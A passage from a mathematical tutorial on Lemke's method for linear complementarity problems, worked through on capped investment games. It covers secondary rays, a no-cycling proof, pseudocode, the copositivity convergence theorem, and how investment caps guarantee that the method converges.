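At the middle vertex player 1 invests 3.5, above its cap of 3, because z0 also appears in the slack row, s1 = 3 + z0 − x1, and relaxes the cap to 3 + z0 = 3.5. With a tax of z0, player 1 wants to invest 4 − z0 and may invest up to 3 + z0. As the tax falls from 4, the desired amount grows and the relaxed cap shrinks until they meet at z0 = 0.5. The cap then binds, so as z0 falls to 0, player 1's investment falls from 3.5 to 3 and the multiplier λ1 = (4 − z0) − (3 + z0) = 1 − 2z0 rises from 0 to 1.

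The method can run without loosening the caps. Garg and Vazirani (2013), in *On Computability of Equilibria in Markets with Production*, remark that d has to be positive only in the rows where q is negative and can be zero elsewhere. The constants in the slack rows are the caps, which are positive, so d = (1,1,0,0) also works for Game A. With this d, x1 rises to 3, where s1 leaves the basis and z0 = 1. Then λ1 rises to 1, where z0 leaves. The method ends at (3, 0) again, and player 1 never exceeds its cap. In other games, changing d can change which equilibrium the method finds.

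### Two ways to stop

The method stops with a solution when z0 leaves the basis. It fails if no basic variable decreases as the entering variable increases, because the ratio test then has no ratios to compare and the edge is unbounded. Such an edge, other than the primary ray, is called a secondary ray.

This happens in the runaway game without caps, here with stand-alone investments of 2 and 1:

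v1 = −2 + x1 − 2x2 + z0

v2 = −1 − 2x1 + x2 + z0

The method starts at z0 = 2, where v1 leaves. Then x1 rises to 1/3, where v2 leaves, and the system becomes

x1 = 1/3 + x2 + v1/3 − v2/3

z0 = 5/3 + x2 + 2v1/3 + v2/3

The complement of v2 is x2, and both basic variables increase as x2 increases, so the method ends on the secondary ray x = (1/3 + t, t), z0 = 5/3 + t for t ≥ 0. Along this ray, the players encourage each other to invest more, and the rising tax offsets this encouragement. This game has no equilibrium, but the method can also end on a secondary ray when a solution exists.

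Suppose a step of t along a secondary ray adds tw to z and tw0 to z0. Then y changes by t(Mw + d w0). Since z, z0 and y must stay non-negative however large t is, w, w0 and Mw + d w0 are all non-negative. Complementarity must also hold for every t, so for each i either w_i or the i-th entry of Mw + d w0 is zero. In other words, w solves LCP(w0 d, M), as Adler and Verma write in their definition of a secondary ray.

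If w were zero and d positive, every y_i would grow without limit, which would force z = 0 and make the ray the primary ray. So w is nonzero on a secondary ray, and we can rescale the direction so that w0 is 1 or 0. A secondary ray therefore requires a nonzero solution of LCP(d,M) if z0 grows along the ray, or of LCP(0,M) if z0 stays constant. In the runaway game, w = (1,1) and w0 = 1, and Mw + d is zero in both rows. The convergence theorem gives conditions on q and M under which the method can't end on either kind of ray.

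### Why the path never returns

Lemke's method cannot cycle if the instance is nondegenerate, meaning that no basic variable is zero along the path and no ratio test ends in a tie. We can prove this by counting the edges that meet at each vertex of the path. If ties occur, the method needs an extra rule to prevent cycling.

At a vertex where the complementarity conditions hold and z0 is positive, one pair has both members nonbasic. Raising either member gives an edge along which the conditions still hold. These are the only two edges the path can use at that vertex, one for arriving and one for leaving. At the first vertex, one of them is the primary ray.

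Suppose the method revisits a vertex, and let P be the first vertex it reaches twice. If P is not the starting vertex, the method has already used both of P's edges, which lead to the vertices just before and just after P on the path. To return to P, it would have to arrive from one of these two vertices. It can't turn round at the vertex after P, because it always leaves a vertex by the edge on which it didn't arrive. It would therefore have to visit one of the two a second time before returning to P, which contradicts the choice of P. If P is the starting vertex, one of its edges is the primary ray, which has no vertex at its other end, and the same argument applies to the other edge. Cottle and Dantzig give this proof and show by example that the starting ray matters. In two of their problems, the path starts at a vertex that isn't at the end of a ray and returns to it after four steps.

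The number of vertices is finite, so a path that never repeats one has to stop. An LCP with m rows has at most m × 2^(m−1) bases containing z0, because one of the m pairs contributes no basic variable and each of the others contributes one of its two members. Game A has 32 such bases, and the method used two of them. With ten players the bound is above ten million, so it guarantees that the path ends but is little help in predicting its length.

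At a solution, each pair has one basic and one nonbasic member, and z0 is nonbasic. Only raising z0 keeps the complementarity conditions, so a solution has a single edge. All the vertices and edges that satisfy the conditions therefore form separate paths and cycles, and every path ends at solutions or on rays. Game A has two paths. The method's own path joins the primary ray to (3, 0), and the other joins the two remaining equilibria:

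| x1 | x2 | z0 | What happens at this vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | Player 2 is at its cap |
| 0 | 2.75 | 0.25 | The cap stops binding, and λ2 reaches zero |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Player 1 is about to start investing |
| 2/3 | 5/3 | 0 | Both players invest |

The method never reaches this second path when it starts from the primary ray. But if we know the equilibrium (0, 2.5), we can find (2/3, 5/3) by letting z0 enter and pivoting as usual. Starting the same way from (3, 0) only leads back to the primary ray.

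The same pairing shows that a nondegenerate LCP has an odd number of solutions if the primary ray is the only ray, because one solution is joined to the ray and the others are joined in pairs. Lemke proved this along with the method. Garg and Vazirani use the argument to show, without a fixed-point theorem, that a class of markets with production has an odd number of equilibria.

The number z0 doesn't have to fall at every step. It does if M is a P-matrix, as *End of Potential Line* (2018) notes, but in other games the tax may have to rise before it can reach zero. Suppose two players have no caps, b = (2, 3), G_12 = 0.5 and G_21 = 4, so that player 1's investment strongly discourages player 2. With d = (1,1) the path is

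| x1 | x2 | z0 | Variable that enters next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | x2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | x1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 5/3 | v2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | none |

Player 2 invests first because it has the higher stand-alone investment. When the tax z0 has fallen to 1, player 1 is ready to invest as well. For taxes between 1 and 5/3, the taxed game has three equilibria: one where only player 2 invests, one where only player 1 invests, and one where both do. Along Lemke's path, the tax falls to 1 while only player 2 invests, rises to 5/3 while both invest, and then falls to 0 while only player 1 invests. A method that only lowered the tax would get stuck at z0 = 1, because the equilibrium it was following disappears there. Lemke's method lets the tax rise again and reaches (2, 0), the only equilibrium of the untaxed game.

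### Pseudocode

The whole method fits in a few lines. In each row, "constant" is the number that stands on the right-hand side without a variable.

```
input: q, M, covering vector d > 0

if q ≥ 0: return z = 0

write the rows  y = q + M z + d z0
r ← the row with the largest −q_i / d_i
solve row r for z0 and substitute into the other rows
entering ← z_r

repeat:
    candidates ← basic variables whose row has a negative
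                 coefficient on entering
    if there are no candidates: return "secondary ray"
    leaving ← the candidate with the smallest
              constant / |coefficient|
    solve the row of leaving for entering
    substitute into the other rows
    if leaving = z0:
        return z  (basic entries equal their constants,
                   nonbasic entries are 0)
    entering ← the complement of leaving
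```

Accounts of the method use different sign conventions. Lemke wrote the problem as Mz − w = q, so his q is the negative of the one used here. *End of Potential Line* and *Constant-Factor EFX Exists for Chores* (2024), a paper on fair division, start from inequalities of the form My ≤ q, which reverses the sign of M. Putting a matrix from one convention into code written for another changes the problem, and the method may then end on a secondary ray even though the original problem has a solution.

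Each pivot updates every row, and each row has a constant and m + 1 coefficients. For a capped game with 50 players, that is about 10,000 numbers per pivot, so a smaller LCP saves computation. *Towards A Goldfarb-Idnani Variant for Strongly Monotone Linear-Quadratic Games* (Bemporad, 2026) compares two LCP formulations for games with quadratic payoffs and linear constraints. One has the same block form as the capped game, with decisions and multipliers as unknowns. The other eliminates the decisions by solving the equations for them, leaving only the multipliers as unknowns.

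On random games with 50 players, five decisions per player and 500 shared constraints, Lemke's method took 147 milliseconds on average with the first LCP and 7 milliseconds with the second. A newer solver, DAQP, took under 2 milliseconds. All of Bemporad's test games have a matrix G with x'Gx > 0 for every nonzero x, which guarantees a single equilibrium. Game A's matrix doesn't have this property, since x = (1, −1) gives x'Gx = −2.

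### The Lemke–Howson method

The Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games follows the same kind of path without an artificial variable. It picks one pair (z_k, y_k) and allows both members to be positive, while all the other pairs stay complementary. It chooses the entering variable by the same rule and stops when z_k or y_k reaches zero. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) uses the fact that the list of basic variables is enough to compute both neighbours of a vertex on such a path exactly, in fractions of manageable length.

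The difficulty is finding a place to start. Cottle and Dantzig note that the path is easy to start if some column of M is entirely positive, because raising that column's variable far enough makes every y_i positive. The LCP of a capped game with two or more players never has such a column. The column of x_i contains a −1 in player i's slack row, and the column of λ_i is zero except in the row of v_i. Lemke's method therefore adds a positive column, called the covering vector.

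Lemke connected the two methods by giving z0 a complement, w0 = k − Σ z_i, where k is larger than the sum of the z_i at any vertex. Then (z0, w0) is the only complementary pair whose members may both be positive. The path now always ends, either at z0 = 0 with a solution or at w0 = 0, which means the original path followed a secondary ray.

For two-player games with finitely many strategies, adding z0 does harm. Cottle and Dantzig write such a game, after making all costs positive, as an LCP in which M has blocks of zeros on its diagonal, and they note that the version with z0 then always ends on a ray after one iteration. This happens even if each player has only one strategy, with a cost of 1. The rows are then, with d = (1,2) to avoid a tie,

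y1 = −1 + z2 + z0

y2 = −1 + z1 + 2z0

The solution is z = (1, 1), where each player plays its only strategy. The method starts at z0 = 1, where y1 leaves, and the rows become z0 = 1 − z2 + y1 and y2 = 1 + z1 − 2z2 + 2y1. Now z1 enters. No variable blocks it, because z1 doesn't appear in the row of z0 and y2 rises with it, so the method stops on a secondary ray with z0 still at 1. The ray's direction is w = (1, 0) with w0 = 0, and w is a nonzero solution of LCP(0,M). The Lemke–Howson method finds the equilibrium of this game at its first vertex.

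## The convergence theorem: copositivity and the solutions of LCP(0,M)

Barring ties, Lemke's method can fail only by ending on a secondary ray. The direction w of such a ray is a nonzero solution of LCP(d,M) or of LCP(0,M), so a guarantee has to deal with both. Theorem 4.4.13 in *The Linear Complementarity Problem*, by Cottle, Pang and Stone (2009), a textbook first published in 1992, does this with one condition on M and one that links M to q:

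If M is copositive and q lies in the dual cone of SOL(0,M), Lemke's method finds a solution of every nondegenerate LCP(q,M).

A matrix M is copositive if z'Mz ≥ 0 for every vector z ≥ 0. The dual cone of a set K consists of all vectors q with q'z ≥ 0 for every z in K, so the second condition requires q'w ≥ 0 for every solution w of LCP(0,M).

### Copositive matrices

For an influence matrix G, whose diagonal entries are 1,

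x'Gx = Σ_i x_i² + Σ_{i<j} (G_ij + G_ji) x_i x_j.

The squares are never negative, so when investments are non-negative, only pairs with a negative combined influence G_ij + G_ji can make the sum negative. Games of pure substitutes are therefore always copositive, however strong the links, but complements can make copositivity fail. If x'Gx is negative, then on average, weighted by investment, the players in x raise each other's marginal payoffs by more than their own investments lower them.

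With two players and a combined influence of s = G_12 + G_21, the sum is (x_1 − x_2)² + (s + 2)x_1x_2. It is never negative if s ≥ −2, and it is negative at x = (1,1) if s < −2. So G is copositive exactly when s ≥ −2.

Positive semidefinite matrices and P-matrices are two better-known classes that overlap with this one. A positive semidefinite matrix has z'Mz ≥ 0 for every z, including vectors with negative entries, so it is always copositive. With two players, M is positive semidefinite when the combined influence is between −2 and 2. A P-matrix has only positive principal minors, which are the determinants of the submatrices formed by choosing the same rows and columns. With two players, M is a P-matrix when G_12 G_21 < 1. The five games below show how the classes differ.

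| Game | G_12 | G_21 | Copositive | Positive semidefinite | P-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 2 | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Inventor and imitator | 2 | −2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong one-sided discouragement | 0.5 | 4 | yes | no | no |
| Runaway game | −2 | −2 | no | no | no |
| Leader and eager follower | 0 | −3 | no | no | yes |

If M is a P-matrix, LCP(q,M) has exactly one solution for every q, as *Cone-Copositive Lyapunov Functions for Complementarity Systems* (2021) recalls. Copositivity does not guarantee this, and Game A has three equilibria.

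The sum x'Gx depends only on the combined influence within each pair of players, so a one-way influence of −2 counts the same as a mutual influence of −1. In general, M is copositive exactly when its symmetric part (M + M')/2 is, and *Stability of the linear complementarity problem properties under interval uncertainty* (2019) uses this fact to consider only symmetric matrices.

Checking each pair of players isn't enough to establish copositivity when there are more than two players. Suppose three players all influence each other with weight −0.6. Each pair has a combined influence of −1.2, which is well above −2, but at x = (1,1,1), x'Gx = 3 − 3 × 1.2 = −0.6. In a game where no pair has a positive combined influence, G is copositive only if it is positive semidefinite. This is because replacing the negative entries of x with their absolute values never raises x'Gx in such a game, so if x'Gx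 is negative for any x, it is negative for some x ≥ 0.

### The directions in SOL(0,M)

A vector w solves LCP(0,M) if w ≥ 0, Mw ≥ 0 and w'Mw = 0. Zero is always a solution, and so is every positive multiple of a solution. The nonzero solutions are the directions in which solutions of LCP(q,M) could grow without bound. To see why, suppose that LCP(q,M) has arbitrarily long solutions z. Then the unit vector z/|z| solves LCP(q/|z|, M). As |z| grows, q/|z| shrinks to zero, and the unit vectors have a limit point w of length 1, which solves LCP(0,M).

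Take two players without caps who each match the other's investment unit for unit, so that G_12 = G_21 = −1. The combined influence is −2, so G is only just copositive. The condition Gw ≥ 0 requires w_1 ≥ w_2 and w_2 ≥ w_1, so SOL(0,G) consists of the nonnegative multiples of (1,1). Since q = −b, the second condition of the theorem becomes b_1 + b_2 ≤ 0. In the following cases player 2 has a negative stand-alone investment, so it invests only if player 1 invests enough.

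| b | b_1 + b_2 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | −1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (1 + t, t) for every t ≥ 0 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | none |

In the last game, player 1 wants to invest 2 more than player 2, and player 2 wants to invest 1 less than player 1, so each round of best responses raises both investments by 1. In the direction (1,1), the encouragement each player gets from the other's investment exactly cancels the diminishing returns on their own, so whether the investments keep rising depends only on the sign of b_1 + b_2.

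If zero is the only solution of LCP(0,M), the second condition holds for every q. Zero is the only solution when M is strictly copositive, meaning that z'Mz > 0 for every nonzero z ≥ 0. The influence matrix of a game of pure substitutes is strictly copositive because its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are nonnegative. Lemke's method therefore finds an equilibrium of every such game, even without caps, as long as no ties occur. *A Complementarity Property of Rank-One Multiplicative Maps* (2026) recalls that, for a matrix with no negative entries, the LCP has a solution for every q exactly when all the diagonal entries are positive.

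### The proof

Suppose that every entry of the covering vector d is positive and that Lemke's method stops on a secondary ray. The ray starts at a vertex (z̄, z̄0) with z̄0 > 0, since otherwise the method would already have found a solution. Its direction (w, w0) has w0 ≥ 0 and a nonzero w that solves LCP(w0 d, M).

The first step shows that z0 stays constant. Complementarity of the direction means that w'(Mw + w0 d) = 0, or

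w'Mw = −w0 d'w.

By copositivity, the left side is at least zero. On the right, d'w is positive because d is positive and w is non-negative and not zero. The equation can therefore hold only if w0 = 0, so w belongs to SOL(0,M).

The second step computes q'w. Let ȳ = q + Mz̄ + z̄0 d be the value of y at the vertex. Complementarity holds all along the ray, so (z̄ + tw)'(ȳ + tMw) = 0 for every t ≥ 0. None of the terms in this product is negative, so each is zero, and in particular

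w'ȳ = 0 and z̄'Mw = 0.

Writing out the first equation gives

q'w = −w'Mz̄ − z̄0 d'w.

Copositivity also fixes the sign of w'Mz̄. For any small ε > 0 the vector w + εz̄ is non-negative, so

0 ≤ (w + εz̄)'M(w + εz̄) = ε w'Mz̄ + ε² z̄'Mz̄,

because w'Mw and z̄'Mw are both zero. Dividing by ε and letting it shrink to zero leaves w'Mz̄ ≥ 0. Therefore

q'w ≤ −z̄0 d'w < 0.

But w lies in SOL(0,M) and q lies in its dual cone, so q'w ≥ 0. This contradiction shows that the method can't stop on a secondary ray. A nondegenerate run has to stop somewhere, so it stops at a solution. ∎

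The matching players with b = (2,−1) illustrate the last inequality. With d = (1,1), the method comes down the primary ray to z0 = 2. Then x_1 rises to 1.5, where v_2 reaches zero and z0 has fallen to 0.5. Next x_2 enters and x_1 rises with it, while z0 stays constant and no variable blocks the increase. The direction is w = (1,1), so q'w = −2 + 1 = −1, which equals −z̄0 d'w = −0.5 × 2. With a tax of 0.5, the stand-alone investments are 1.5 and −1.5. These sum to zero, and the taxed game has a ray of equilibria. The method follows this ray, so the tax stays at 0.5.

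The proof uses nondegeneracy only to ensure that the method stops, and a tie-breaking rule can replace that assumption. The proof does need every entry of d to be positive. With a covering vector such as (1,1,0,0), d'w can be zero, and both steps then need another argument.

### A player with no best response

Copositivity alone doesn't ensure that a solution exists. The simplest example is

M = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], q = (−1, 1).

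The two variables can be read as an investment x and a multiplier λ. The rows v = −1 − λ and s = 1 + x then describe a player who gains 1 from every unit it invests and whose only constraint, x ≥ −1, doesn't cap investment. The player always gains by investing more, so it has no best response. Accordingly, v is negative for every λ ≥ 0, and the LCP has no solution.

M is copositive, because z'Mz = −z_1z_2 + z_2z_1 = 0 for every z. But SOL(0,M) contains w = (1,0), and q'w = −1, so the second condition fails. With d = (1,1), Lemke's method lowers the tax to 1, where the player is indifferent between all levels of investment, and then x increases without bound. Replacing the useless limit with a real cap, x ≤ 1, reverses the signs in M, giving M = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. SOL(0,M) then consists of the nonnegative multiples of (0,1), and q'w is positive for every nonzero w in this set. The method finds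 x = 1 with λ = 1.

*Multi-Agent Decentralized Network Interdiction Games* (Sreekumaran, Hota and colleagues, 2015) quotes the theorem with SOL(q,M) where it should have SOL(0,M). In the example above, SOL(q,M) is empty. Every vector trivially lies in the dual cone of the empty set, so the misprinted version would wrongly guarantee a solution. The misprint doesn't affect the paper's result, because the lemma it proves for its own game uses SOL(0,M).

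*Rigid body time-stepping schemes in a quasi-static setting* (Gavrea, 2011) quotes a companion result from the same textbook, Theorem 3.8.6, which requires that v ≥ 0, Mv ≥ 0 and v'Mv = 0 together imply v'q ≥ 0. The paper simulates a robot fitting a peg into a hole, and the unknowns include the contact forces. The matrix is copositive, and the problem is solvable whenever the combined forces that the contacts can exert form a cone that contains no complete line. If the cone does contain a line, the contacts can push in opposite directions and cancel each other out, however hard they push, and in practice the peg jams.

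### The older guarantee for copositive-plus matrices

An older guarantee, which goes back to Lemke, places a stronger condition on M and a weaker one on q. A matrix is copositive-plus if it is copositive and, for z ≥ 0, z'Mz = 0 implies (M + M')z = 0. For such a matrix, barring ties, Lemke's method finds a solution whenever the problem is feasible, meaning that some z ≥ 0 satisfies q + Mz ≥ 0. So if the method ends on a secondary ray, these linear inequalities have no solution, even without the complementarity condition.

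This follows from the newer theorem. Let M be copositive-plus, let z be feasible, and take any w in SOL(0,M). Since w'Mw = 0, the extra property gives M'w = −Mw. Feasibility and w ≥ 0 then give

0 ≤ w'(q + Mz) = q'w + z'M'w = q'w − z'Mw.

Both z and Mw are non-negative, so z'Mw ≥ 0 and hence q'w ≥ 0. Thus q lies in the dual cone of SOL(0,M), as the theorem requires.

Every positive semidefinite matrix is copositive-plus, because if z'Mz = 0, then z minimises this quadratic form and the gradient (M + M')z must be zero. Linear programs and convex quadratic programs lead to LCPs with positive semidefinite matrices, so Lemke's method either solves them or shows that they have no solution. The matching players' matrix is also positive semidefinite. With b = (2,−1), its inequalities require x_1 − x_2 to be at least 2 and at most 1, so the LCP has no solution and the method correctly fails to find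 one.

The derivation used M'w = −Mw only to conclude that M'w ≤ 0 for every w in SOL(0,M). Copositive matrices with this weaker property are called copositive-star, and the same guarantee applies to them.

For other copositive matrices, a feasible problem may have no solution. Take M = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and q = (−1, 1). The point z = (0,1) is feasible, with y = (0,1). But no solution exists, because y_1 ≥ 0 requires z_2 ≥ 1, complementarity then requires y_2 = 0, and y_2 = 1 + z_1 is at least 1. For matrices without negative entries, *A Complementarity Property of Rank-One Multiplicative Maps* shows that feasibility guarantees a solution for every q if and only if each row with a zero on the diagonal is all zeros. Both rows of this M violate that condition. M is also the matrix of the two-player game with one strategy each, on which Lemke's method failed although a solution existed. In that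 game q = (−1,−1), and the ray's direction w = (1,0) gives q'w = −1, so the theorem does not apply.

Soon after Lemke's method appeared, Lemke, Cottle and Habetler studied copositivity in *On classes of copositive matrices* (1970). In *The Linear Complementarity Problem* (1971), Eaves defined a class L of matrices for which the method either finds a solution or shows that none exists. The class includes certain copositive matrices, certain matrices with non-negative principal minors, and the matrices of two-player games with finitely many strategies. Adler and Verma place both the copositive-plus and the copositive-star matrices in L. Eaves also stated what Pang and Gowda (1993) call the "basic theorem" of complementarity, crediting Lemke with a constructive proof. The theorem is that every LCP, solvable or not, has an associated augmented problem that has a solution. Pang and Gowda note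 that many existence results for LCPs follow from it.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Lemke's method can succeed when either condition fails. The leader and the eager follower from the table have G_12 = 0 and G_21 = −3, so G isn't copositive: x = (1,1) gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. With b = (2,1), no caps and d = (1,1), the path is

| x_1 | x_2 | z0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |

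The end point is the game's only equilibrium, since the follower wants 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. The method was bound to reach it because, as Adler and Verma note, LCP(τd, M) has no nonzero solution for any τ ≥ 0 when M is a P-matrix, so the method cannot end on a secondary ray.

Lemke's method can also find a solution when the second condition fails. Let M = [[0, 1], [1, 1]] and q = (−1,−3). M is copositive, and SOL(0,M) consists of the nonnegative multiples of (1,0), so q'w is negative for every nonzero w in this set. The method starts at z0 = 3, raises z_2 to 3 and stops at the solution z = (0,3). The theorem excludes every ray on which the method could end, including rays that its path never reaches.

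The first step of the proof also needs less than copositivity. It shows only that LCP(d,M) has no nonzero solution, and Adler and Verma point out that this holds for every positive d exactly when M is semimonotone. Semimonotone matrices include all copositive matrices and all matrices with non-negative principal minors. In a game without caps, semimonotonicity means that if every player has a negative stand-alone investment, nobody invests in any equilibrium. The runaway game lacks this property. With b = (−1,−1), no player would start alone, yet an investment of 1 by each player is also an equilibrium, because −1 + 2 × 1 = 1. For semimonotone matrices that aren't copositive, the second step of the proof fails, and one needs other ways to handle the rays on which z0 stays constant.

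### Testing for copositivity

Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete (Huang and Xie, 2026, *A finite-termination algorithm for testing copositivity over the semidefinite cone*). If M is not copositive, a vector z ≥ 0 with z'Mz < 0 is a short proof of that. But no known algorithm confirms copositivity in polynomial time for every copositive matrix, and finding one would prove that P = NP. Testing for positive semidefiniteness, by contrast, takes little more than Gaussian elimination.

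A symmetric matrix is copositive if and only if no submatrix formed from the rows and columns of a group of players has an all-positive eigenvector whose eigenvalue is negative. For the three players with mutual influences of −0.6, the whole group fails this test, since (1,1,1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The test has to check every group, and the number of groups doubles with each added player, so it is practical only for small games.

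Up to four players there is a simpler description, because a symmetric copositive matrix is then always the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. With five players this breaks down. The standard example, the Horn matrix, fits a game in which five players sit in a ring. Each has an influence of −1 on its two neighbours and of 1 on the two players across from it. Here x'Gx can be written in two ways:

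(x_1 − x_2 + x_3 + x_4 − x_5)² + 4x_2x_4 + 4x_3(x_5 − x_4)

(x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4 + x_5)² + 4x_2x_5 + 4x_1(x_4 − x_5)

For non-negative investments, the first expression is non-negative when x_5 ≥ x_4, and the second is non-negative when x_4 ≥ x_5. So the matrix is copositive, although it isn't a sum of the kind just described.

The search for a vector that refutes copositivity can be written as a capped investment game. *Integer matrices that are not copositive have certificates of less than quadratic complexity* (2013) minimises x'Mx over a box and examines the optimality conditions. With a symmetric G in place of M, these are the equilibrium conditions of the game with b = 0 and all caps equal to 1. Complementarity gives x'Gx = −Σ λ_i at every equilibrium. If G isn't copositive, the minimum is negative, so the game has an equilibrium in which some player is at its cap and wants to invest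 more. No such equilibrium exists when G is copositive. For example, when both players of the runaway game invest 1, each has a multiplier of 1, and x'Gx = 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. The paper also shows that such an equilibrium exists at a vertex of a system of linear equations, which limits the number of digits needed to write it when G has integer entries.

Recognising P-matrices is also coNP-complete, so switching to them doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (2026) restates this known result and extends the hardness to every class that contains all P-matrices and only matrices with non-negative principal minors.

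In many applications the structure of the game settles the question without a test, as it does when all influences are substitutes. Otherwise one can simply run Lemke's method. If it ends on a secondary ray, the proof above shows how to extract the reason from the ray's direction w:

- If z0 grows along the ray, w'Mw = −w0 d'w is negative, so w proves that M isn't copositive.
- If z0 stays constant and q'w < 0, w is a solution of LCP(0,M) that violates the second condition.
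- If z0 stays constant and q'w ≥ 0, then w'Mz̄ is negative, and w + εz̄ refutes copositivity for any small enough ε.

The runaway game is an example of the first case, with w = (1,1) and w'Gw = −2.

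## What investment caps add to the guarantee

The convergence theorem requires M to be copositive and q to lie in the dual cone of SOL(0,M). In a capped investment game, M = [[G, I], [−I, 0]] and q = (−b, u). The caps ensure that q meets its condition for every b, so the theorem requires only that G be copositive. With a suitable covering vector, Lemke's method is guaranteed to converge even without that condition.

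### Checking the two conditions

For z = (x,λ) the product Mz is (Gx + λ, −x), so

z'Mz = x'Gx + x'λ − λ'x = x'Gx.

The multipliers cancel. M is therefore copositive exactly when G is, and no cap, however tight, can change that.

Now take a solution w = (x,λ) of LCP(0,M). The lower half of Mw is −x, which must be non-negative, and x itself must be non-negative, so x = 0. What remains is Mw = (λ,0), which is non-negative for every λ ≥ 0, and w'Mw = 0. Hence

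SOL(0,M) = {(0,λ): λ ≥ 0}, and q'w = u'λ ≥ 0 for every w in this set,

because no cap is negative. The caps leave only the multipliers free to grow without bound. The theorem then gives a result with no condition on b:

If G is copositive, Lemke's method with a positive covering vector finds an equilibrium of every nondegenerate capped investment game.

The guarantee always covers free-riding games, in which G has no negative entry, with or without caps. Without caps, it covers them because G is strictly copositive. The matrix M of a capped game is never strictly copositive, since z'Mz = 0 at every point (0,λ). For the same reason, M is never d-regular, Adler and Verma's term for a matrix for which LCP(τd, M) has only the zero solution for every τ ≥ 0. A d-regular matrix rules out secondary rays for every q, whereas the argument for capped games depends on the lower half of q consisting of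 caps.

With two players, the test is G_12 + G_21 ≥ −2. One player can therefore encourage the other arbitrarily strongly, as long as the other discourages the first enough to keep the sum at −2 or above.

The matching players, with G_12 = G_21 = −1, sit exactly on the boundary. With b = (2,−1) and no caps they have no equilibrium, and Lemke's method ends on a ray. If each has a cap of 3, the run with d = (1,1,1,1) is

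| x_1 | x_2 | λ_1 | z0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The edge from the second vertex to the third follows the old ray but ends when player 1 reaches its relaxed cap of 3.5. Along this edge, both investments rise together while the tax stays at 0.5. The method then changes direction and reaches the equilibrium (3, 2).

Here the caps created the equilibrium that the algorithm found. With a cap of U instead of 3, the equilibrium is (U, U − 1), so a modeller who adds a large cap only to make the method converge gets an answer that depends on that arbitrary number. The modeller can check for this by solving the game again with higher caps. If the investments rise with the caps, the uncapped model may have no equilibrium.

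### Game B

In Game B two players encourage each other strongly:

G = [[1, −2], [−2, 1]], b = (1, 0.5), u = (2, 2).

Player 1 always invests at least 1, so player 2's target is at least 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 and player 2 invests the cap of 2. Player 1's target is then 5, so player 1 also invests 2. The only equilibrium is (2, 2), with multipliers (3, 2.5). The combined influence is −4, and x'Gx = −2 at x = (1, 1). G is therefore not copositive, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

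With d = (1,1,1,1) the rows are

v1 = −1 + x1 − 2x2 + λ1 + z0

v2 = −0.5 − 2x1 + x2 + λ2 + z0

s1 = 2 − x1 + z0

s2 = 2 − x2 + z0

The method comes down the primary ray to z0 = 1, where v1 leaves. Then x1 enters and rises to 1/6, where v2 leaves, and the system becomes

x1 = 1/6 + x2 − λ1/3 + λ2/3 + v1/3 − v2/3

z0 = 5/6 + x2 − 2λ1/3 − λ2/3 + 2v1/3 + v2/3

s1 = 8/3 − λ1/3 − 2λ2/3 + v1/3 + 2v2/3

s2 = 17/6 − 2λ1/3 − λ2/3 + 2v1/3 + v2/3

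The complement of v2 is x2, so x2 enters next. As x2 increases, x1 and z0 also increase, and neither slack depends on x2, so no variable blocks the increase. The method stops on the secondary ray x = (1/6 + t, t), z0 = 5/6 + t, even though the game has an equilibrium.

As in the runaway game without caps, the rising tax offsets the players' encouragement of each other. The caps do not stop the investments from growing. The covering vector relaxes the caps by z0, so they rise exactly as fast as the investments.

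With d = (1,1,0,0) the caps stay at 2. The first two vertices are the same as before, and then x1 reaches its cap:

| x1 | x2 | λ1 | λ2 | z0 | Variable that enters next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x1 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | x2 |
| 2 | 11/6 | 0 | 0 | 8/3 | λ1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/2 | λ2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5/2 | 0 | none |

The tax must rise from 5/6 to 8/3 while the two investments reinforce each other. It falls again once player 1 reaches its cap. Player 2 soon reaches its cap too, and lowering the tax further then only raises the multipliers.

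### No secondary ray, for any G

If every cap is positive and the covering vector is 1 on the investment rows and 0 on the cap rows, then no secondary ray exists, whatever the influence matrix G. This is why the second run succeeded, and it does not depend on the numbers in Game B.

The rows are v = −b + Gx + λ + z0·1 and s = u − x, where 1 is the vector of ones. Suppose a ray starts at the vertex (x̄, λ̄, z̄0) and has direction (ξ, μ, ζ), whose entries are nonnegative and not all zero.

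The slacks s = u − x must stay non-negative along the whole ray, so no entry of ξ can be positive. Hence ξ = 0, and the investments stay at x̄.

Suppose next that some multiplier grows, so μ_i > 0. Then λ_i is positive along the ray, so complementarity requires s_i = 0, which means x̄_i = u_i > 0. Complementarity between x_i and v_i then requires v_i = 0 along the ray. But v_i changes at the rate μ_i + ζ > 0, which is a contradiction, so μ = 0.

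Only ζ is left, and it must be positive. Every v_i then grows at the rate ζ and is positive beyond the vertex, so x̄_i = 0 for every player. Every slack equals its cap, which is positive, so λ̄ = 0 too. The ray therefore consists of the points with x = 0 and λ = 0 at which only z0 grows. That is the primary ray, which the method has left and can't return to. ∎

The matrix G could affect the rates only through Gξ, and the fixed caps make ξ zero, so the proof needs no assumption about G or b. The second and third steps use the fact that the caps are positive. A player with a cap of zero can only invest nothing, so it can be removed from the game before starting.

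For nondegenerate capped investment games, Lemke's method gives a proof that an equilibrium exists without using Brouwer's theorem. The number of equilibria is also odd, because the ends of the method's paths come in pairs and every end except the primary ray is an equilibrium. Game A has three equilibria and Game B has one.

### How much weight the cap rows can bear

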